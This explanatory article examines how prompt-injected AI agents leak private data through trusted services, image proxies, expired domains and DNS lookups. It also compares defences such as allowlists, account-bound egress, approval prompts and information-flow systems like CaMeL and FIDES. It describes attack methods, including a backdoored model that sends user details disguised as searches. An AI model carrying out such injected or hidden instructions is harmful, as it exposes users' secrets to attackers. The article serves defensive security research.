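A request can expose data without containing it. In August 2025, thieves used stolen GitHub tokens to make public 10,767 private repositories containing 82,901 secrets, according to GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked credentials. Such a request identifies a repository and changes one setting, so a scanner would find no secret in it.

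### Five failures

The cases fall into five groups, based on why an address list let the data through. Where no filter was running, as in the Pacman and Jira demonstrations, the table gives the destination a filter would have checked.

| Failure | Case | Write action | Audience | Destination | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service is the destination | GitHub MCP server | Commit and pull request | Anyone | GitHub | Later scans and optional limits |
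| | Azure DevOps | Comment on a pull request | Contributor without access to the source | Azure DevOps | None at publication |
| | Comment and Control (Copilot Agent) | Commit | Anyone, if the repository is public | GitHub | No complete fix announced |
| | GitLost | Comment on an issue | Anyone | GitHub | Changed documentation |
| | Jira | Comment on a ticket | Customer | Atlassian | Advice to customers |
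| | Supabase | New row in a table | Customer | Supabase | Read-only mode recommended |
| | ServiceNow | Edited ticket description | User who filed the ticket | ServiceNow | Changed documentation |
| | Google Calendar | New event | People who can see its details | Google | Mitigation, details not published |
| | PipeLeak | Email | Recipient | Salesforce | Confirmation by default |
| A vendor's server relays | CamoLeak | One image per character | Owner of an outside server | GitHub's image proxy | No images in the chat |
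| | EchoLeak | Image | Owner of an outside server | Microsoft Teams | Fix on Microsoft's servers |
| | SearchLeak | Image | Owner of an outside server | Bing | Fix on Microsoft's servers |
| The domain is open to all customers | Bard | Image | Author of a script | Google | Apparently a filter on image addresses |
| | Superhuman | Image | Creator of a form | Google | Patches, details not published |
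| | Claude Cowork | File upload | Holder of another account | Anthropic's API | Only the session's own token works |
| | Claude Code | Requests for files | Anyone who checks the download counts | Hugging Face | Fix in a new version |
| An entry changes owner | ForcedLeak | Image | Domain's new owner | Expired domain on the list | Domain recovered, untrusted links removed |
| Data leaves before the filtered request | SalesBleed | Name lookup | Owner of the name server | Usual DNS resolver | Link removal corrected |

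A better list of allowed addresses would have stopped the leaks through an expired domain or a relay, and perhaps the one through Hugging Face. It would not have stopped the leak through Anthropic's API, where the attacker and the victim upload files to the same address, or SalesBleed, where the data left in a name lookup.

A list of allowed addresses can't stop data from leaking to the service the integration uses, because removing that service (GitHub, for example) from the list would also disable the integration.

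The groups overlap slightly. PipeLeak could also count as a relay, since Salesforce's mail system carried the records to an outside mailbox. Several attacks also needed a plain programming error in the safeguard, such as overlooking a link notation (EchoLeak) or missing some addresses (SalesBleed). Vendors can correct such errors without giving up address lists.

### What address filters do stop

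Without a filter on addresses, an attacker can have the agent send data straight to the attacker's own server. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily this works. The test agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. It could send web requests and had sensitive data in its context. The user always asked it to summarize a web page, which contained instructions to send the data to a collecting server.

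The researchers put the instructions in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the data whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs, at least one request reached the collecting server. In 95% of those 423 runs, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on answers alone would have missed the theft. Another 120 runs with harmless pages produced no such requests.

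The agent was more reliable when it had to send the data whole (238 of 240 runs) than in pieces (185 of 240). Splitting makes each request harder for a scanner to recognise. According to the paper, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. The paper gives 16% for the first three requests together, which can't be right because that share can't be lower than the share for the first request alone.

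The researchers then compared defences, using the simplest version of the attack and 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 |
| Instruction and tags together | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 0 |

With the allowlist on, the agent still tried to send the data in every run, and the list blocked every attempt. The blocking was nearly certain, because the list had four domains and the researchers chose an attacker's domain outside it. Still, it shows that a filter can work even when the model obeys the attacker. If the attacker had used an account on one of the four domains, the same list would have let the data through. Lan and colleagues warn of related problems, such as compromised sites and redirects on trusted ones.

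Lan and colleagues' results for two content filters are harder to use. They counted attempted leaks in only 23% of runs with a keyword filter, and in none with a filter for random-looking strings. But both filters act only after the agent has composed its request, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries to leak data. They suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is on, but don't explain how it could detect the monitoring.

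The figures for instructions and tags probably don't carry over to the strongest current models, because the test model was small and the researchers made conditions easy for the attacker. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 are far lower, though they come from a different test. But Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models may also carry out injected instructions more competently. The allowlist would block the same domain whichever model was used.

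A filter can also help when there is no injection to detect. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained a hidden behaviour into open models. When a question contained certain ordinary technical terms, the agent looked up stored details about the user and sent them to the attacker's server in a request disguised as a search. They note that strict lists of permitted connections reduce this risk in centrally hosted services. People who run downloaded models themselves often leave outgoing connections unrestricted.

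Some commercial products have lacked an effective filter too. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported that a prompt injection could make Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, send Jira and Confluence data to an attacker's own server, even when an organisation had switched off web search. A working allowlist would have blocked that server and stopped the leak. PromptArmor had told Atlassian about the flaw in May, but The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. Atlassian had fixed a separate Rovo flaw, found by Varonis, on 8 July. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reported any use against a real organisation.

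### Real thefts through GitHub

Criminals have already used GitHub to carry stolen data out of real companies. In the documented cases, ordinary malware, not an AI integration, wrote the data to GitHub.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. On each infected computer, a script collected credentials and uploaded them to a public repository it created under the victim's own GitHub account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half still worked when it checked.

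In one step, the malware prompted AI coding assistants on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to search for sensitive files, but it didn't need them for the upload. It tried this search on 366 systems, and only 95 produced the requested list. GitGuardian believes many of the assistants refused.

A self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud followed in September. It infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Shai-Hulud sent stolen credentials to an address the attacker controlled and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. CISA advised companies to block the outside address's domain. For GitHub, which software companies need, it recommended removing unneeded apps and turning on secret scanning alerts.

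The second wave, in November, used new public repositories. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports more than 18,000 of them, and Cybersecurity Help's *Second wave of Sha1-Hulud npm attacks hits hundreds of packages* more than 27,000. SiliconANGLE (2025) explains that using GitHub let the malware blend in with developers' normal traffic. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists this under the general category "Exfiltration to Code Repository". GitGuardian reports that malware from the same family was still sending secrets to GitHub in August 2026.

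In April 2026, malware was found in a tampered command-line version of Bitwarden, a password manager. GitGuardian (2026), drawing on an analysis by JFrog, reports that the malware first tried to send stolen data to the attackers' domain. If it couldn't reach that domain, it created a repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. A filter that blocked the domain would therefore have triggered the upload to GitHub.

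It is unclear how well this fallback worked. It relied on GitHub tokens that the attackers had left in public messages, and every token GitGuardian found was invalid by the time it checked. The malware would also have rejected one of the replacement domains because that domain's entry was too long.

### What an attacker gives up on a trusted service

One argument for filters is that they at least force attackers onto services that keep records and can remove what they store. The Nx theft partly supports this. GitHub quickly deleted most of the repositories. At one point GitGuardian's records listed 1,346 of them, while GitHub still showed about ten. Because the stolen data had been public, GitGuardian could also identify working keys and let developers check whether theirs were among them. It could not have done this if the data had gone only to a private server.

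But the deletions came too late to protect the secrets. Nearly 1,400 repositories were open at the peak, and GitGuardian considers it likely that the attackers had copied them all. Other criminals could have copied them too. The mass exposure of private repositories began the next day, with tokens from the first theft. Owners can cancel a stolen token once they learn of the leak, but they have no way to cancel leaked salary details or a leaked legal letter.

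Investigators who trace the account that published the data often find another victim. GitGuardian says the November malware needed a valid GitHub token to publish anything, and Cybersecurity Help reports that the malware could put one victim's secrets in another victim's repository. An injected agent likewise writes from its user's account. The attacker's account appears only on the planted issue or ticket, and anyone can read a public comment without signing in.

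Attackers leave a clearer trail when they receive the data in their own account, as with Superhuman's Google form or the uploads to Anthropic. Google and Anthropic can close such an account and look for other victims in it. The victim can't see the account's records and has to ask the vendor for help. An attacker who signed up with false details may lose only the account. A private server also leaves records with the companies that rent out the server and register its domain.

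On balance, the traces left on a trusted service help with cleaning up and warning people, but they are a much weaker reason to expect that the attacker won't get the data.

### Injections found outside research

Public evidence of theft through injected agents still consists mainly of demonstrations and attempts. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google used software to find typical phrases and Gemini to assess whether they were out of place, then had people check the results. Most of the injections found were pranks, advertising tricks or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

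An archive of public web pages is a poor place to look for attacks on integrations because it doesn't contain the mailboxes, help desks and sales records where many of the demonstrations began. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, published evidence of injections on real websites in the same week as Google. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* had reported others in March, including a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI ad reviewer.

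Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes tools that criminals sell by subscription, from about $150 a month, to generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. In its examples, the instructions tell an agent to email spreadsheets to a given address or upload data to a location the attacker controls. An allowlist could stop such an upload unless the location is on a service the company already uses. Proofpoint adds that most reports of prompt injection still come from research, not observed attacks.

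## Controls that check the reader, the account or the data

A company that has to allow GitHub or Google as a destination can still check which account a request uses, whether the complete address already existed, whether a person agrees to the write, or who is entitled to read the data.

| Control | What it checks | A leak it would have stopped | A leak it would have let through |
|---|---|---|---|
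| Account-bound egress | The account a request uses | File uploads from Claude Cowork | The Pacman pull request |
| Exact-address check | The complete address | Emails in the address of a Google form | The GitLost comment |
| Human approval | Whatever the person reads | A ticket reply that the engineer refuses | Any write that someone approves unread |
| Information-flow control | Where data came from and who may read it | The Pacman pull request | Keys that an agent finds through an unlabelled tool |

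### Admitting only the organisation's own accounts

Account-bound egress permits traffic to a shared service only for named accounts or organisations. A company can do this with a decrypting proxy that drops any request whose access token isn't one of the company's own. Alternatively, the proxy can add the organisation's identifier to each request so that the service can reject anyone signed in to a different organisation. The second method needs the provider's help, but the company doesn't have to keep a list of valid tokens.

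Anthropic used the first method to fix Cowork. The same kind of rule could hinder the malware that published one victim's secrets from another victim's GitHub account, because the second victim's token would be foreign to the first victim's network.

The rule does nothing when the agent writes from the victim's own account. The Pacman pull request, Copilot's commit, the GitLost comment and the Jira reply all came from accounts that the rule would have to allow.

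Account-bound egress also fails when a request can reach the attacker's form or file without a login. The request that submitted Superhuman's emails didn't need the attacker's login because the form accepted answers from other people. Claude Code could also request a public file on Hugging Face without using the attacker's account. To stop these leaks, a control would have to check who owns the form or file. The service has that information, but a proxy usually can't get it from the request. Account-bound egress is therefore most useful for services that require a key for every write, such as file storage or an AI company's API.

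### Checking the complete address

The ChatGPT safeguard described earlier looks up each complete address in an independent index of the web. If the index doesn't contain the address, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user the address with a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

This check would have caught the image addresses in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, since both contained newly stolen text. It is weaker against CamoLeak, which used an address prepared in advance for each character. OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes or refusing a second visit to the same address within a session. Repeated characters would then leave gaps in the stolen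 text.

A vendor also has to apply the check in every product. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, and warns that developers may not know about a safeguard their own company built. The leak through Codex in April 2026 fits that warning.

### What a person sees before approving

Approval can stop any of these leaks if the person notices what is wrong. Many tool confirmations show only the tool's name and inputs, which wouldn't reveal that part of the Pacman readme was private or that a Jira comment would reach the customer.

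OpenAI says it may show the user what data a link would send from the conversation to a third party. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* proposes dialogs that highlight where untrusted data came from, or which data would reach new people and who they are. Its sample rule for Teams, the workplace chat service, lists the new readers by account identifier. A finished product would need to show names, because few employees could recognise a colleague from a string of letters and digits.

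A better approval prompt won't help much if it appears too often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, where the user's task was only to post a comment or upvote a post. If a person had to approve every consequential action, such as a click or typed text, the GitLab tasks needed about three approvals each. The paper cites older studies in which people became used to security prompts and stopped considering them carefully. It didn't measure this fatigue itself, so it doesn't show how many of the prompts a person would read.

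Approval also fails if an attacker can influence what the approval prompt shows. Kolluri and colleagues use fixed rules to determine when the agent must ask for approval, so an injection can't stop it from asking. They leave the design of the approval prompt to future work.

### Labels for secrecy and integrity

Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, and blocks writes whose audience is wider than the label allows. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, describes one version in its account of integrity filtering. In this version, every agent and every object, such as an issue or a file, has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records which restricted places the data came from, and the integrity label records how far the data can be trusted.

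Two rules govern secrecy:

- **Reading:** The agent's label must contain every tag on the object it reads.
- **Writing:** The object's label must contain every tag on the agent that writes to it.

If the bicycle shop's agent has an empty secrecy label, that label must gain the tag "shop" before the agent can read the shop's private repository.

| What the agent tries to do | Agent's secrecy label | Object's secrecy label | Result |
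|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a public issue | { } | { } | Allowed |
| Read the private repository | {shop} | {shop} | Allowed |
| Comment on a private issue | {shop} | {shop} | Allowed |
| Comment on a public issue after reading the private repository | {shop} | { } | Refused |

The last comment fails because the public issue's empty label doesn't contain "shop". Both comments on the public issue go to the same address from the same account, and they differ only in what the agent had read before each one.

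This comparison doesn't use the text of the comment, so the agent can't get around it by summarising or translating a private file, as it could with a proxy that looks for copied passages. But the rule also stops the agent from correcting a typing error on the public issue once it has read the private repository. Labels restrict only what the agent does after that read, whereas Invariant Labs' one-repository rule would have blocked the read as well.

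A label can also name the people who may read something. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule for combining such labels. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then text that a model produces from x and y has the readers

R(x) ∩ R(y),

which means only those who may read both. The agent may send the text if every recipient is in that set.

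Microsoft illustrates this with an example that involves no attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unreleased sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read a text based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied to him without asking.

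### Filtering by who wrote the text

GitHub already uses integrity labels in Agentic Workflows to decide what an agent may read. The highest main level is "merged", for code that maintainers have accepted. The other main levels are for content from the project's owners, members and collaborators ("approved"), other contributors ("unapproved"), and people with no history in the project ("none"). A separate level excludes blocked users.

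According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a repository with these workflows, every public repository has a default minimum level of "approved". As in lockdown mode, an agent at this setting wouldn't see a stranger's issue. For agents that sort new issues, GitHub recommends "unapproved". That level includes anyone who has had a pull request merged, so an attacker could qualify by getting a small correction merged.

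Maintainers can raise an individual issue to "approved" by adding a label or, if they turn the feature on, a thumbs-up. This is quicker than changing the filter, but it approves the whole issue, including any hidden text that GitHub failed to remove.

The filter enforces integrity but not secrecy. GitHub Next says the system tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet prevent leaks to unauthorised destinations. An agent that has accepted an outsider's issue and holds a broad token could therefore still post a private repository's readme, as in GitLost.

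Content in private repositories automatically counts as "approved". That rule is reasonable for a small team, but it wouldn't have helped in a case like the Azure DevOps one, where the attacker was a contributor with legitimate access to one project.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

If an agent has a single label for everything it has read, one email from an outsider marks its whole context as untrusted, and one private file marks it as secret. The agent may soon be unable to do much. Two designs from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping data away from the model that makes the plan.

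Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops Willison's earlier "dual LLM" idea, which divides an agent's work between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a short Python program for the task.
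2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results without showing them to the privileged model.
3. When the program needs a summary or a detail from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text. This model can't call tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against the labels on the data.

The labels record where each value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026).

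In the Pacman case, the owner asked only to see the open issues. The privileged model would have written a program to fetch and summarise them, with no step that read private repositories. The planted issue could have distorted the summary, but it couldn't have added that step. If the owner had asked for a task that used both private and public repositories, the policy would have had to stop the leak.

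The standard test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

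Later tests by other teams confirmed CaMeL's security, but it completed far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 37.5% of the tasks, about half its rate with the policies off. The teams used different models and set-ups, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a company shouldn't count on the original 77%.

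CaMeL lowers the task completion rate less for stronger models, because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, which is difficult for a weak model. On a different set of 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these losses come from the division of work and don't include legitimate writes that a policy would refuse.

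### FIDES: hiding only what needs hiding

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool or have a separate, isolated model answer a question about the data. The main model can also read the data directly, but its context then becomes untrusted, which restricts its later actions.

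FIDES can also limit the isolated model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. An agent could then learn whether an email asks for a meeting without reading the email. A yes-or-no answer can mislead the agent, but it is too short to contain an attacker's instructions.

The researchers combined two policies in their tests. One permits a consequential action only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. The other permits the agent to send data only to people allowed to read it. Some tools had to satisfy one specific policy, and others could satisfy either.

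| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES.

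FIDES depended on the policies to stop attacks, and 21 succeeded without them. Hiding data let it complete some of the tasks that the ordinary agent could not complete under the policies. Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than that agent with the same policies, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. On GPT-4o, it still completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Many of the banking failures were intentional refusals, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an injection tries to make an agent do.

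Costa and colleagues didn't optimise FIDES for speed, and each question to the isolated model adds a turn. The overhead can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one test of these agents reported in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. A version of FIDES added 29.6 times as many because it resent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

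### Leaks that labels can miss

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss a leak when a program changes a value only if a secret is true. CaMeL labels the value as secret only if the program changes it, so an unchanged value still appears public even though it reveals that the secret is false. They also found that CaMeL's retries of failed programs could leak a secret one bit at a time. FIDES deliberately allows a related leak, in which an observer may learn a little from which tools the agent calls. Preventing this completely would block most public actions after any private read.

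Garby and colleagues' system tracks labels through every step, and the proof checker Lean has verified its security guarantees. On the banking tasks, only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user told the agent to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had replaced. Labels can mark such a file as untrusted but can't show that the bill is false.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three agents, each protected by CaMeL, send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The ServiceNow attack also used one agent to reach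 another's tools.

Their repair gives agents a separate channel for data. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the test provides little evidence about new attacks on the strongest models. The researchers warn against treating the results as proof of general immunity.

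Images in an answer to the user need their own check because they can send data out. FIDES checks tool calls but by default treats the answer as harmless. Microsoft suggests treating links to any host outside an allowlist as a public channel. This would cover an attacker's own server, but stopping CamoLeak would also require treating GitHub's image proxy as a public channel.

### From research to products

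Microsoft and GitHub have begun adding labels to ordinary integrations. GitHub's MCP server can now mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. In Microsoft's example, which resembles the Pacman attack, a policy stops the agent from posting in public after it has read both an outsider's issue and a private repository.

The labels block nothing by themselves. A separate service enforces them, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the server's labelling code as of May. GitHub Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, has an experimental option to enforce policies, but only for selected tools on GitHub's server. If an agent finds a key by running a command, as in Comment and Control, the command-line tool would have to label it. Microsoft has also released FIDES in Agent Framework, its software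 for building agents, where a developer can choose whether to block a call that violates a policy or ask a person about it.

A system that labels data only "public" or "private" can't distinguish two private projects with different members, so it could miss a leak between them like the one in Azure DevOps. Lists of readers are more precise but need current information from the service. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams looks up a channel's members before the agent posts. It allows the message if all of them may read the text, or if the agent chose to send it in a trusted context. Otherwise it prompts the user.

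A company has to build this for every service it connects. Microsoft offers a gateway for MCP servers that don't supply labels, but someone must write a labelling function and choose or write a policy for each tool.

### When private data has to reach someone new

The main objection to information-flow control is that useful work often requires sharing private data with a wider audience. The bicycle shop's order book is for staff, but a customer asking about a late delivery needs the delivery date from it. A rule that lets only staff see anything from the order book would block any reply that included that date.

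In tests, security policies often stop agents from completing tasks, and newer designs haven't solved this. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a system from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks needed flows that "no secure policy would admit". The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) blocked all but one attack but completed only about as many tasks as CaMeL.

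More accurate labels solve part of the problem. If the shop labels each order as readable by its staff and the customer who placed it, the agent can send that customer the delivery date without asking, but it still can't include the last ten buyers' addresses.

When a rule on data flow would block a legitimate release, that release can be allowed explicitly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established exceptions to such rules. Declassification permits a specified release of secret data, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, a manager could declassify one sales figure for one customer without releasing the whole sales report.

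Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that adds endorsement to FIDES and takes the policies into account when it plans. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. They left out general declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Prudentia instead asks the user about each call that would need it. This suits write-back channels, where the recipient matters as much as the data.

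| Agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The approval counts are totals for AgentDojo, averaged over five runs. No people took part, so the researchers counted the actions that failed a policy check and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks. Labels therefore reduce the number of decisions, but the person still has to make the remaining ones correctly.

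Endorsing an email is riskier than approving a single reply, because one hasty click can make an attacker's email trusted for the rest of the task. An agent that answers customers overnight could send the replies that pass the policy and hold the others until an employee can review them.
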